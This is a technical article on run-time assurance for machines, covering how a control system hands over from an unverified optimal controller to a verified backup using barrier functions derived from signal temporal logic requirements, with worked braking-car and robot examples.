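# Switching from an Optimal Controller to a Safe Backup with Barrier Functions Derived from Temporal Logic

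## The two controllers, the safe set and the barrier function

Switching from an optimal controller to a safe backup is a control engineering technique for running a machine whose main control program nobody has managed to prove safe. A controller is a program, or sometimes a person, that reads the condition of a machine and chooses what the machine does next, such as how hard to brake or how much thrust to apply. The *optimal controller* runs the machine most of the time. Engineers have trained or tuned it for performance, often as a neural network, and it is too complicated to verify. The *backup controller* is simpler and performs worse, but it has been proved to keep the machine safe when it starts from any of a known set of conditions. A switching rule transfers control to the backup while the backup can still keep the machine safe, and this transfer is called the *hand-over*.

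In one form of the technique, engineers write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "always" or "within 30 seconds". They then derive a *barrier function* from the formula. This function computes a number from the machine's current condition, and the number stays at or above zero while the machine remains recoverable. Engineers can use this number in training the optimal controller or to decide when to hand control to the backup.

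### Why engineers verify the backup

Verifying a controller means proving that it meets its requirement in every situation it could face. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that in commercial aviation, the safety case has to cover any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to reach that many hours, so testing alone is not enough, and proofs about large neural networks are mostly infeasible.

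A proof about the backup takes less work because it doesn't involve fuel economy, comfort or speed. It gets no harder when the optimal controller grows, and engineers need not repeat it after retraining that controller. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the arrangement is meant to raise confidence in the whole system and does not justify installing an optimal controller that nobody trusts at all.

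In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), the computer scientist Lui Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. A programmer has verified a slow bubble sort but cannot verify a faster, more complex program. The fast program runs in its own virtual machine and may reorder the items but not add, delete or alter any. A short verified routine checks whether its output is in order. If the output is out of order, or the fast program overruns its time limit, bubble sort sorts the items instead. The final output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person did the sorting in its place.

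A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list because you can't tell whether it is right by looking at the command alone. Sha's method checks where the command would take the machine. If the simple backup controller could still stabilise the machine from there, the system accepts the command, and otherwise it rejects it. This check requires knowing which states the backup can recover from, but not whether the optimal controller's command is a good one. Most of the theory is about working out those states.

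### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* is the standard design of this kind. It has three parts: an optimal controller, a backup controller, and a switching rule that chooses between them. (Some authors split the switching rule into a monitor and a piece of decision logic.)

Its developers first built it to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while those systems were running. Factories had a similar need. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant that never installed a proven process improvement, because the last change to the control code had brought production down. The usual protection at the time was to run identical copies of a program and take a majority vote. This did not protect against design errors, because every copy contained the same ones. It also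 led to what they call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old ones outvote the new, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version takes the system down.

Sha and colleagues addressed this by letting the programs differ, as long as each one kept the plant within the same requirements. They demonstrated the approach with a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum, and invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and to insert any application-level bug they liked. They report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

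Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a plasma deposition process used in making semiconductors. Ferreira and Krogh (1998), in *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Networks Estimates of Stability Regions*, were already using neural networks in the switching rule, which they tested on the depth control of a submerged vessel. Sha published the general principle in 2001 under the name "using simplicity to control complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis supervised by Sha, interprets it as a way to combine any two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

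Sha's best-known example in service is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated and specific to the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the 777 within the envelope that the secondary controller can stabilise. The argument for relying on the 747 laws is that they are simple and have more than 25 years of use behind them, which is good evidence but weaker than a proof.

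### State, safe set and recoverable region

The *state* x of a machine is a list of numbers that is enough to predict its motion once the inputs are known. For a car approaching an obstacle, the state can be the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. A *controller* is a rule that chooses the *input* u based on x. The input must come from a limited set U, because brakes and engines have limits. The *dynamics*, dx/dt = F(x, u), describe how the state changes. Once the controller is fixed, this equation determines all future states from any starting state.

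The *safe set* contains the states in which the machine is not currently violating the requirement, but from some of these states a later violation is certain. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which is in the safe set because it has not hit anything, yet is certain to crash. The hand-over therefore depends on the *recoverable region*, the states from which the backup controller keeps the requirement satisfied from then on. This region lies inside the safe set and is nearly always smaller.

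A set is *forward invariant* if a system that starts in it never leaves it. The recoverable region is forward invariant under the backup controller, because if the backup can keep the machine safe forever from one state, it can also do so from every state the machine passes through afterwards. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the aim of safety verification as finding a forward invariant set inside the safe set, ideally the whole safe set. When the machine's brakes are limited, the whole safe set usually cannot be made forward invariant.

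Whether a set is forward invariant depends on both the machine and its controller. A backup that brakes more gently has a smaller recoverable region, and one that can swerve as well as brake may have a larger one. The largest safe region that any admissible controller could keep the machine inside is called the viability kernel.

The term "safe set" has different meanings in the literature. Hobbs and colleagues call the safe set defined above the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for the forward invariant part of it. Other authors use "safe set" for whatever region their barrier function defines.

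### The barrier condition

Listing every recoverable state is hopeless for most machines, so engineers look for a function h of the state that is non-negative on a region they can protect and negative outside it. The function is a barrier function if, along the machine's motion,

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh for some positive constant γ.

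The left side is the rate at which h changes. Deep inside the region, h is large, so the right side is a large negative number and h may fall quickly. As h gets smaller, so does the permitted rate of fall. At h = 0 the right side is zero, so h cannot decrease and the state cannot cross the boundary. With α(h) = γh, the condition keeps h(t) at or above h(0)·e^(−γt), which shrinks but never reaches zero.

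If a gust or a modelling error pushes the state outside the region, h becomes negative, which makes the right side positive, so h has to rise. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) proved in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* that, under mild assumptions, the state then returns towards it.

Invariance depends only on how h changes at the boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace this result to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a region with a smooth boundary is invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. Barrier certificates in the 2000s required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the region, which is safe but far too strict. Under that rule, a car half a kilometre from an obstacle could not reduce its margin at all. The term −α(h) relaxes the rule in the interior and keeps Nagumo's condition at the boundary.

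Two kinds of barrier function appear in what follows, and they do different jobs. A *barrier certificate* is about one fixed controller. The input has already been settled, so the inequality either holds at every state in the region or it does not, and if it holds, that controller is safe there. A *control barrier function* leaves the input open. At every state there must be at least one admissible u for which the inequality holds:

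max over u in U of dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

A control barrier function sorts the inputs available at each moment into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Any reasonably smooth controller that always picks an acceptable input keeps the state in the region. A *safety filter*, which alters an unsafe action as little as possible instead of handing over control, needs such a function. The function doesn't prove anything about a particular controller, so proving the backup safe requires a barrier certificate.

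### A braking car

As an example, a car drives toward a stationary obstacle at speed v, in metres per second, and must always keep the gap d, in metres, at 2 or more. Its dynamics are dd/dt = −v and dv/dt = u, where u is the acceleration. The brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s², so u ≥ −5, and the car does not reverse. The gap requirement can be written as a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for timed requirements on real-valued signals. The formula's score, or *robustness*, at a given instant is d − 2.

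The obvious candidate for a barrier function, d − 2, is positive exactly when the car meets the requirement with room to spare, but it does not work. Its rate of change is −v, which does not depend on u, so braking cannot change that rate instantly. At d = 2 the barrier condition becomes −v ≥ 0, which is false for any car still moving forward. Most position limits in robotics have this defect, as Ames and colleagues point out in their 2019 survey, because a force changes position only by first changing speed.

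The repair is to count the road the car needs for stopping. Under full braking the speed after t seconds is v − 5t, so the car stops after v/5 seconds. In that time it covers v·(v/5) − ½·5·(v/5)² = v²/10 metres. Subtract this and the required 2 metres from the gap:

h = d − 2 − v²/10

At d = 50 and v = 20, the car needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. It comes to rest 10 metres from the obstacle, 8 more than the required 2, so h = 8. At d = 40 and the same speed, d − 2 is still 38, well above zero, but h = −2 because full braking would bring the car to rest just as it touched the obstacle.

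The derivative of h is dh/dt = −v − (v/5)u. Under full braking, u = −5, this equals 0, which satisfies the inequality wherever h ≥ 0. So h is a control barrier function, and it is also a barrier certificate for the backup controller that always brakes fully. In this example, the region h ≥ 0 is exactly the recoverable region, and no other controller could protect a larger one because none can stop the car sooner.

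The choice of α determines how early the restriction takes effect, but does not move the boundary of the safe set. With α(h) = h, the car at 50 metres and 20 m/s must already be braking at 3 m/s² or more. With α(h) = 2.5h, it may still coast, but coasting at that speed uses up the 8 metres of margin in 0.4 seconds.

The value of h is the lowest value that d − 2 will take if the backup starts braking now. Taking the worst future value under a given backup also yields a control barrier function for other machines, under conditions given in the 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues.

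If a barrier function ignores the limit on braking, the controller may have to exceed that limit to keep the car safe. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) simulates a car on adaptive cruise control closing on a slower one, with the rule that the gap in metres must be at least 1.8 times the speed. With this rule as the barrier function, the car kept its distance but braked and accelerated harder than the intended comfort limits. With a second barrier function, based on the stopping distance at a quarter of gravity, the car braked earlier and stayed within both the distance rule and the force limits.

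Engineers can use h in two places. The first is training, where they add a term to the optimal controller's reward that falls as h approaches zero, so the controller learns to slow down in good time. This changes how the controller tends to behave, but an unfamiliar situation could still leave the car 41 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, where h = −1 and the car can no longer brake in time to avoid it.

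The other place is the switching rule. The car computes h many times a second and hands control to the backup when h drops to a small positive threshold. This limits the car in the same way whether the driver is a well-trained network, a badly trained one or a distracted human, provided that the brakes deliver 5 m/s² and the sensors measure d and v correctly. Training still matters, because a network that seldom brings h near the threshold will seldom trigger hard braking.

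## Writing the requirement in temporal logic and scoring it

The braking car's requirement, "always d ≥ 2", is one of the simplest safety formulas in signal temporal logic (STL). STL grew out of linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into system design in the 1970s. An LTL formula describes the order in which true-or-false facts occur, so it can require a reply after every request but cannot set a deadline in seconds. Later logics added clock time, and STL added inequalities about real numbers such as speeds and distances.

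### Syntax and robustness rules

An STL formula describes a *signal*, which is a record of the state over time. Its smallest part is a *predicate*, an inequality of the form f(x) ≥ 0. The predicate d ≥ 2, for example, becomes d − 2 ≥ 0. Engineers join predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and with three operators about time. Each of these carries an interval [a, b], counted in seconds from the moment of evaluation:

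- always[a,b] φ: φ holds at every moment in the interval.
- eventually[a,b] φ: φ holds at some moment in the interval.
- φ until[a,b] ψ: ψ holds at some moment in the interval, and φ holds at every moment before that.

"If φ then ψ" is shorthand for "not φ, or ψ".

The robustness ρ of a formula comes from the robustness of its parts, starting with the predicates:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
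|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x(t)) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always[a,b] φ | minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t+a to t+b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | maximum over t′ from t+a to t+b of: the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) over t″ from t up to t′ |

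These rules, given in Donzé and Maler's *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), restate a measure that Fainekos and Pappas had proposed. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes them as still the most common choice in testing and monitoring.

Suppose a car follows another and measures gaps d of 12, 7, 4 and 6 metres, one second apart. Scoring the predicate d ≥ 2 by d − 2 gives 10, 5, 2 and 4. Over these four readings, "always d ≥ 2" has robustness 2, the lowest score, and "eventually d ≥ 2" has robustness 10, the highest.

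Scoring "until" takes more steps. Suppose the car's speeds at the same moments are 12, 8, 4 and 4 m/s, and it must keep the gap at 2 metres or more until its speed falls to 5 m/s or less, within 3 seconds. The scores for the speed predicate 5 − v are −7, −3, 1 and 1. For each second, take the smaller of the speed score and the lowest gap score before then. At second 2 these are 1 and 5, so the result is 1. Second 3 also gives 1, and seconds 0 and 1 give −7 and −3. The robustness is the largest of these results, 1.

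It is useful to check the rules against such an example before programming them, because published lists contain errors. Baird and Coogan, in *Runtime Assurance from Signal Temporal Logic Safety Specifications*, print the maximum for "always" and the minimum for "eventually". With that version, the four gaps would score 10 under "always", so a car that had nearly crashed would get the score of its safest moment. This appears to be a misprint, since their case study makes sense only under the standard rules. They also swap the two parts of "until", as do Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020) in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*.

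### What the score guarantees

A positive score means that the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it violates it. *Koopman Temporal Logic and Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) counts a score of zero as satisfied, while Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, treat it as inconclusive. For example, a gap d of exactly 2 metres scores zero for both d ≥ 2 and d > 2, but satisfies only the first.

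The size of the score is a margin for error. If a signal has a score of size r, any other signal whose predicate values differ from the original's by less than r at every moment gets the same verdict. In the example, if each of the four readings is off by less than 2 metres, the true values also satisfy the requirement.

The true margin can be larger than the score. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal stays at 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. It would have to move by 2 to violate this requirement, but the score is only 1 because each alternative has a margin of 1. In a more extreme case, every signal satisfies "always (x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0)", but a signal that stays at 0 scores zero. The score is exact for a satisfied formula built only from "and" and "always", if each predicate is scored by its distance from violation. Many safety requirements have this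 form.

Readings taken once a second also miss changes between readings. Fainekos and Pappas show that a sampled score can support a conclusion about the continuous signal if the signal cannot change too much between samples. If the gap in the example can change by at most 5 metres per second, it never fell below 2.5 metres. If it can change by 8 metres per second, it could have dropped to 1 metre between the last two readings, and the score of 2 would be misleading.

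### The horizon of a formula

The *horizon* of a formula is how far into the future a signal must run before the formula has a definite score. A predicate has horizon 0, and "not" leaves the horizon unchanged. "And" and "or" take the larger horizon of their two parts. "Always[a,b]" and "eventually[a,b]" add b to the horizon of the formula inside them, and "until[a,b]" adds b to the larger horizon of its two parts.

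Baird and Coogan use an example requirement adapted from the monitoring of an engine's air-to-fuel ratio. The output must stay within 10% of its target, but it may leave that range for up to two seconds if it then returns and stays in range for two seconds. As a formula, this is "if y is out of bounds, then eventually[0,2] always[0,2] y is in bounds". The horizon is 2 + 2 = 4 seconds, or 16 steps for a controller that acts every quarter of a second.

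When y leaves its range, we can't yet tell whether the formula is violated. A controller has to predict the next four seconds and also meet deadlines set earlier. Baird and Coogan's safety filter therefore checks the formula at past time steps as well as future ones, going back as far as the horizon.

This difficulty does not arise for the braking car. "Always d ≥ 2" with no end time has an infinite horizon, but the formula inside "always" has horizon 0, so the present gap is enough to tell whether the car is violating it now. A requirement with a longer inner horizon needs some memory or a clock, which makes a barrier function harder to construct.

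### Smooth versions of the score

Designers often want to raise the score by adjusting a planned path or the weights of a neural network. They usually use the gradient, which measures how much the score changes with each small adjustment. The exact minimum is awkward to use with gradients because it responds only to the lowest reading, 4 metres in the example, and its gradient jumps whenever a different reading becomes the lowest. Mixed-integer programming handles the exact minimum without smoothing, but Gilpin and colleagues note that for linear systems the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of predicates and time steps.

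A common replacement for the minimum of the scores z₁, …, zₘ is

−(1/k) ln Σ exp(−k·zᵢ)

where k is a positive constant that sets how closely the formula follows the true minimum. With k = 1 and the scores 10, 5, 2 and 4, the sum is about 0.160 and the result is 1.83. Every reading now has some influence. About 84% of the gradient falls on the 4-metre gap, 11% on the 6-metre gap and 4% on the 7-metre gap.

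This smooth minimum never exceeds the true one, so a positive result still proves that the signal satisfies the formula. The error is at most ln(m)/k. With four readings and k = 1 the bound is 1.39, but it grows with the number of readings. A car that holds a steady gap of 3 metres for 100 readings has an exact score of 1 and a smooth score of −3.6, so its smooth score is negative even though it met the requirement throughout. To keep the error below 0.1 metres over 100 readings, k must be about 46, and the gradient then falls almost entirely on the lowest readings again. *STLCG++* (2025), which computes these scores for gradient-based training, describes the usual compromise of starting with a smoother approximation and making it more accurate towards the end.

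The matching formula for the maximum, (1/k) ln Σ exp(k·zᵢ), is unsafe because it overestimates the true value. Suppose a car needs at least one of two escape lanes, and each is half a metre too narrow. Both lanes score −0.5, but with k = 1 their smooth maximum is 0.19, a positive score that would allow a manoeuvre with no way out. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) subtracts ln(2)/k from the smooth maximum of two parts, which restores −0.5 here. Gilpin and colleagues instead use a weighted average of the scores, which puts the most weight on the largest and can never exceed the true maximum.

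"Not" can undo this protection, because negating an underestimate gives an overestimate. Gilpin and colleagues therefore first rewrite the formula so that "not" applies only to predicates, whose values are exact. They prove that a positive smooth score then guarantees satisfaction for any formula with finite time bounds.

### Other meanings of "robust"

Control engineers also call a system robust when it tolerates disturbances such as gusts, worn brakes or errors in the model. That kind of robustness describes the machine and its controller, whereas an STL score describes one recorded or predicted signal. A car can score 2 on a dry road even if its controller would fail on a wet one.

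Fainekos and Pappas point out that if disturbances move the signal by less than δ, and the undisturbed signal scores more than δ, then every disturbed signal also satisfies the formula. Applying this result requires working out δ from the dynamics, because the score doesn't provide it.

*Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (Tabuada and Neider, 2015) introduces a logic, rLTL, for requirements of the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system keeps its guarantee". In ordinary LTL, a single breach of the assumption releases the system from the guarantee. rLTL is meant to let a small breach of the assumption excuse only a small breach of the guarantee, and to define "small" without asking the designer for any numbers.

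Their propositions are simply true or false at each step. The formula "always p" then takes one of five values, depending on how often p holds over an infinite run:

| Value | Behaviour of p |
|---|---|
| 1111 | holds at every step |
| 0111 | fails at some steps, but only finitely many |
| 0011 | holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | holds at some steps, but only finitely many |
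| 0000 | never holds |

The four digits are, in order, the ordinary truth values of "always p", "eventually always p", "always eventually p" and "eventually p". If the assumption "always p" has the value 0111, the implication from "always p" to the guarantee "always q" is fully true as long as "always q" has at least the value 0111, meaning that q fails only finitely many times.

*From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the benefit of rLTL monitoring with a drone that should remain stable throughout its mission but has a shaky take-off in bad weather. An ordinary LTL monitor reports a violation and can never revise that verdict. The rLTL monitor reports a partial violation and refines its verdict once the drone steadies.

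These values do not directly give a barrier function, because they do not measure how close the machine is to danger. A car heading for a wall satisfies "no collision" at both 50 metres and 1 metre, and the value drops only at impact. The values below 1111 also depend on the infinite future. After any finite stretch of driving that contains one failure and one success, 0111, 0011 and 0001 are all still possible.

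The grading also ignores how severe a failure is. One fatal crash followed by endless safe operation would get 0111, the mildest violation. The logic is better suited to requirements whose violation a system can recover from, such as the drone's stability, than to those where a single failure is final.

### Errors in the formula

A proof about the backup controller is only as good as the formula it starts from, and people often write formulas that don't mean what they intended. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked users to formalise this sentence: at some time in the first 30 seconds, the vehicle's speed will go over 100 and stay above 100 for 20 seconds. One user with a background in formal logic wrote

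eventually[0,30] (if v > 100, then always[0,20] v > 100)

This formula is true of every possible drive. If the speed is ever at or below 100 in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, so the implication holds. If the speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, the "then" part holds at the start. A car that stays at 10 therefore scores 90. Replacing "if … then" with "and" gives the intended requirement, and the same car scores −90.

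Dokhanchi and colleagues built a tool that looks for such faults and ran it on 87 formulas from an earlier study of a graphical editor. Five failed the check for formulas that are always true or can never be true. Nine more had a redundant part, and another five had a part that made no difference to whether the formula could hold. The remaining 68 passed, but they could still have expressed a different requirement from the one their author intended.

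A sound formula can also go untested. "If speed goes over 80, engine speed must stay over 4,000" holds on any drive that never reaches 80. At a steady speed of 40, the formula scores at least 40 whatever the engine does, so a high score on such a drive is no evidence about the engine.

Taking the minimum of margins in different units causes another problem. Another of the tasks set by Dokhanchi and colleagues requires speed under 100 and engine speed under 4,000 rpm. At a speed of 95 and 3,950 rpm, the margins are 5 and 50, so the score is 5, the speed margin. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 5% for the vehicle speed and 1.25% for the engine speed, which makes the engine the tighter constraint. This scaling doesn't change whether the requirement is met, but it affects which danger a barrier function or a reward based on the score responds to first. The "until" example above has the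 same flaw because it compares metres with metres per second.

Since "always" takes a minimum, its score depends only on the worst moment. A car that dips to 4 metres once scores 2, the same as a car that stays at 4 metres for the whole drive. "Eventually" takes a maximum, so its score depends only on the best moment. Donzé and Maler compare signals that should become positive within a time window. One is positive for much of the window, another spikes briefly, and another barely meets the deadline. They all get the same score because they reach the same peak, even though a slight delay would make the last one violate the requirement. Donzé and Maler therefore define a separate *time robustness*, which measures how far events can shift earlier or later before the verdict changes.

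The time bounds determine whether anyone can detect a violation. "Always d ≥ 2" fails as soon as the gap is too small, although no finite drive can confirm it for all time. A finite drive can confirm "Eventually the car stops" but can't refute it, because without a deadline the car could always stop later. No finite observation can confirm or refute "Always eventually p" without bounds. Mascle and colleagues report that 44% of the formulas in one earlier set of experiments could reach a point after which an ordinary LTL monitor would never give a verdict. Adding a deadline makes violations detectable, since "Always, within 30 seconds, p" fails as soon as p has been false for a full 30 seconds.

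Reading a formula carefully is an unreliable way to check it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people STL formulas that constrained an agent in a grid version of capture the flag. Participants judged whether each formula guaranteed a win, allowed a losing plan, or could not be satisfied by any plan. On average they were right 45% of the time. They tended to accept formulas, and were wrong more often than right about those that allowed the agent to lose. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident.

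Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried active learning, in which people construct example runs. Average accuracy was 65% and did not differ significantly between people who used the method and people who did not. Both experiments used a grid game, so the figures may not carry over to engineers checking a system they know well, but they do make it hard to rely on a reviewer's approval alone. Scoring a few invented runs that ought to fail takes little effort, and scoring the run with the car crawling along at 10 would have exposed the faulty speed formula.

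None of these checks will find a hazard that the formula omits. "Always d ≥ 2" has no term for the vehicle behind, the lane markings or a cyclist alongside. A backup controller that brakes fully on a motorway can satisfy the formula and still cause a rear-end collision. The formula would give that drive a positive score, and any barrier function derived from it would omit the same hazards.

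## Turning the formula into a barrier function

A robustness score measures a whole trajectory, but a switching rule has to use the current state, before the rest of the trajectory exists. Suppose a robot must come within 1 metre of a point p within 10 seconds and is now 8 metres away. At its top speed of 2 m/s, it can meet the deadline with 6 seconds left, but not with 1 second left. A barrier function for a requirement with a deadline therefore depends on the time as well as the state.

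Ideally, the function would be non-negative at exactly those combinations of state and time from which the machine can still satisfy the formula. Su, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Switching Controller Synthesis for Hybrid Systems Against STL Formulas*, compute these combinations for machines that switch between a few modes. In one of their examples, the liquid in a reactor rises by 1 metre per unit of time while a pipe is open and falls at the same rate while it is closed. The level must stay between 0 and 4 metres until some moment between times 3 and 4 when it is between 3 and 5 metres. From time t, the level can rise by at most 4 − t metres by time 4, so it must already be at least t − 1 metres to reach 3 metres. A level of 1 metre is therefore high enough at time 1 but too low at time 2.5.

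Few machines are this simple. When the rates of change depend on the state, Su and colleagues only approximate the set from the inside. Even with polynomial constraints, the work needed for the exact calculation can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. The constructions below are used to search for a region that is easier to compute but usually smaller than the ideal one.

When a barrier function b(x, t) includes the time, the region where b ≥ 0 can move, grow or shrink, and the barrier condition needs an extra term:

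max over u in U of [(∂b/∂x)·F(x, u) + ∂b/∂t] ≥ −α(b)

The term with F is the rate at which b changes because of the machine's motion, and ∂b/∂t is the rate at which b would change even if the machine stood still.

### A region that shrinks towards the deadline

Lindemann and Dimarogonas, in *Control Barrier Functions for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, choose b so that it never exceeds the predicate's score f(x) at the moments that decide whether the formula holds. The moments depend on the operator:

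- For "always f(x) ≥ 0", b must be at most f(x) throughout the interval.
- For "eventually f(x) ≥ 0", b must be at most f(x) at one moment in the interval, which the designer picks.
- "Until" needs two functions. One treats the second part of the formula like "eventually", and the other treats the first part like "always" up to the chosen moment.

In each case, b must also be non-negative at the start. If the controller then keeps b non-negative, f(x) is non-negative whenever the formula requires it to be, so the formula holds.

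Suppose the robot starts 20 metres from p. The predicate's score is 1 − |x − p|, and a suitable barrier function is

b(x, t) = γ(t) − |x − p|, with γ(t) = 21 − 2t

The region b ≥ 0 is a disc around p whose radius shrinks from 21 metres to 1 metre in 10 seconds. The robot starts inside it, with b = 1. If it is still inside at the deadline, it is within 1 metre of p. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) gives the general form of b as the predicate's score plus a function of time alone. Here that function is 20 − 2t, which reaches zero at 10 seconds.

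The formula does not determine γ, so the designer chooses a schedule for shrinking the radius. A radius that stayed at 21 metres for 9 seconds and then collapsed would express the same requirement, but it would let the robot leave nearly all the driving to the last second.

When several subtasks are joined by "and", Lindemann and Dimarogonas combine their functions with the smooth minimum, taking k = 1. If the result is non-negative, every subtask is on schedule, but the result can also be negative at an acceptable start. For example, if two subtasks each start at b = 0.5, their smooth minimum is −0.19, so the designer has to allow more slack or rescale the functions.

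Finished subtasks can also conflict with later ones. In one example, a robot must be within 10 metres of the origin at some time between 5 and 15 seconds, and within 10 metres of the point (100, 100) from 55 to 60 seconds. If the robot still had to be near the origin at 55 seconds, no position would satisfy both conditions. The method therefore drops each subtask's function when that subtask's interval ends. Dropping a condition cannot shrink the allowed region, so a robot that was inside it remains inside.

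They simulated five robots with a 90-second list of meetings and individual tasks. At each step, the controller solved a small optimisation problem to find an input that satisfied the barrier condition. This took an average of 5 of the 10 milliseconds available per step on a two-core computer. *Barrier Function-based Collaborative Control of Multiple Robots under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2021) extended the approach to robots whose motions affect one another.

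A barrier function that depends on time is reliable only if the robot's clock is accurate. If the clock jumps forward by 0.9 seconds, the disc immediately shrinks by 1.8 metres, and b can drop from 1 to −0.8 even though the robot has not moved. If the clock jumps back by the same amount, the robot can arrive 0.9 seconds late. *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (Malik, 2026) simulates two robots on crossing paths with a clock correction of this size. The correction pushed the barrier value below zero in the middle of the manoeuvre, and the robots collided.

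### Limits on speed and force

The guarantee from Lindemann and Dimarogonas assumes that the inputs have no limit and can push the state in any direction. The robot in the example has to cover 19 metres in 10 seconds, an average of 1.9 m/s. If its top speed is 1.5 m/s, it will still be 5 metres from p at the deadline, but b equals 1 at the start, which doesn't indicate that the robot will be late.

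With α(b) = b, the barrier condition requires a speed towards p of at least 2 − b. The required speed is 1 m/s at the start, which the robot can manage. But even at full speed the robot loses half a metre of slack every second, so after 1 second the condition requires more than 1.5 m/s and no admissible input satisfies it.

A robot with a top speed of 1.95 m/s could do the task, but this γ is still wrong for it. At the edge of the disc it would need 2 m/s, so a slow start could leave it unable to keep up. The remedy is to let the disc shrink at the robot's own top speed. Buyukkocak, Aksaray and Yazıcıoğlu (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions with Actuation Constraints under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, do this by measuring the margin in seconds:

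b(x, t) = time left + (predicate's score) / (top speed)

For the 1.5 m/s robot, this is initially 10 − 19/1.5, or about −2.67. The designer therefore knows before the robot sets off that it would arrive about 2.67 seconds late.

Their method also handles targets that lie in opposite directions. In one example, a point starts at position 8 and must reach 10 or more within 5 seconds, and 5 or less at some time between 1 and 6 seconds. The point cannot follow a schedule that demands steady progress towards both targets. An earlier method relaxed one of the conditions and missed its deadline. Buyukkocak and colleagues instead choose the order of the targets in advance and add a second barrier function, which subtracts the travel time for the whole sequence from the time left for the later task.

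At an illustrative top speed of 1.5 units per second, going to 10 first takes 1.33 seconds. The method allows 4 seconds for the way back because it assumes that the point leaves the first target from its far side, at 11. The second function starts at 6 − 1.33 − 4 = 0.67, which is positive, so this order works. The reverse order would take 6 seconds by the same calculation, which exceeds the 5-second deadline for reaching 10. The far-side assumption makes the guarantee hold however the point crosses the first target, but it can rule out a feasible sequence.

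In a larger test with six regions, their controller took 0.48 seconds to compute the whole run, compared with 9.24 seconds for mixed-integer programming, but used about 19% more control effort. The proof covers only machines whose input directly sets their velocity, dx/dt = u. The braking car is not such a machine, and it also violates the assumption that the input can push the state in any direction.

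For machines with more complicated dynamics, *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) trains a neural network to adjust the barrier's parameters. The training score combines satisfaction of the formula, compliance with the input limits and whether the barrier conditions have a solution. In the paper's simulations, the adjusted parameters did much better than fixed ones under tight input limits.

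### Obstacles, alternatives and nesting

Some formulas cause problems even for a robot with unlimited speed. Lindemann and Dimarogonas give the example of a robot that must stay at least 15 metres from the point (50, 50) for 15 seconds and come within 10 metres of (90, 90) between 5 and 15 seconds. Near (38, 38), with the obstacle between the robot and the target, moving towards the target raises the target's function exactly as fast as it lowers the obstacle's. The combined function has a gradient of zero there, so no velocity can stop it from falling as time passes.

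Their theorem excludes such cases, which is a serious restriction because much of what robots do involves avoiding one thing and reaching another. A planner can get around this by first choosing a route past the obstacle. In *STL-GCS* (2026), for example, a planner searches a graph of moving convex regions, and barrier functions keep the robot inside the regions it chooses.

"Or" creates a different problem. If a robot may go to either of two places, the region b ≥ 0 can consist of two separate discs. If one disc shrinks to nothing while the other remains, a robot in the shrinking disc cannot stay in the region, even though the region never becomes empty. Lindemann and Dimarogonas leave "or" out of their formulas for temporal tasks.

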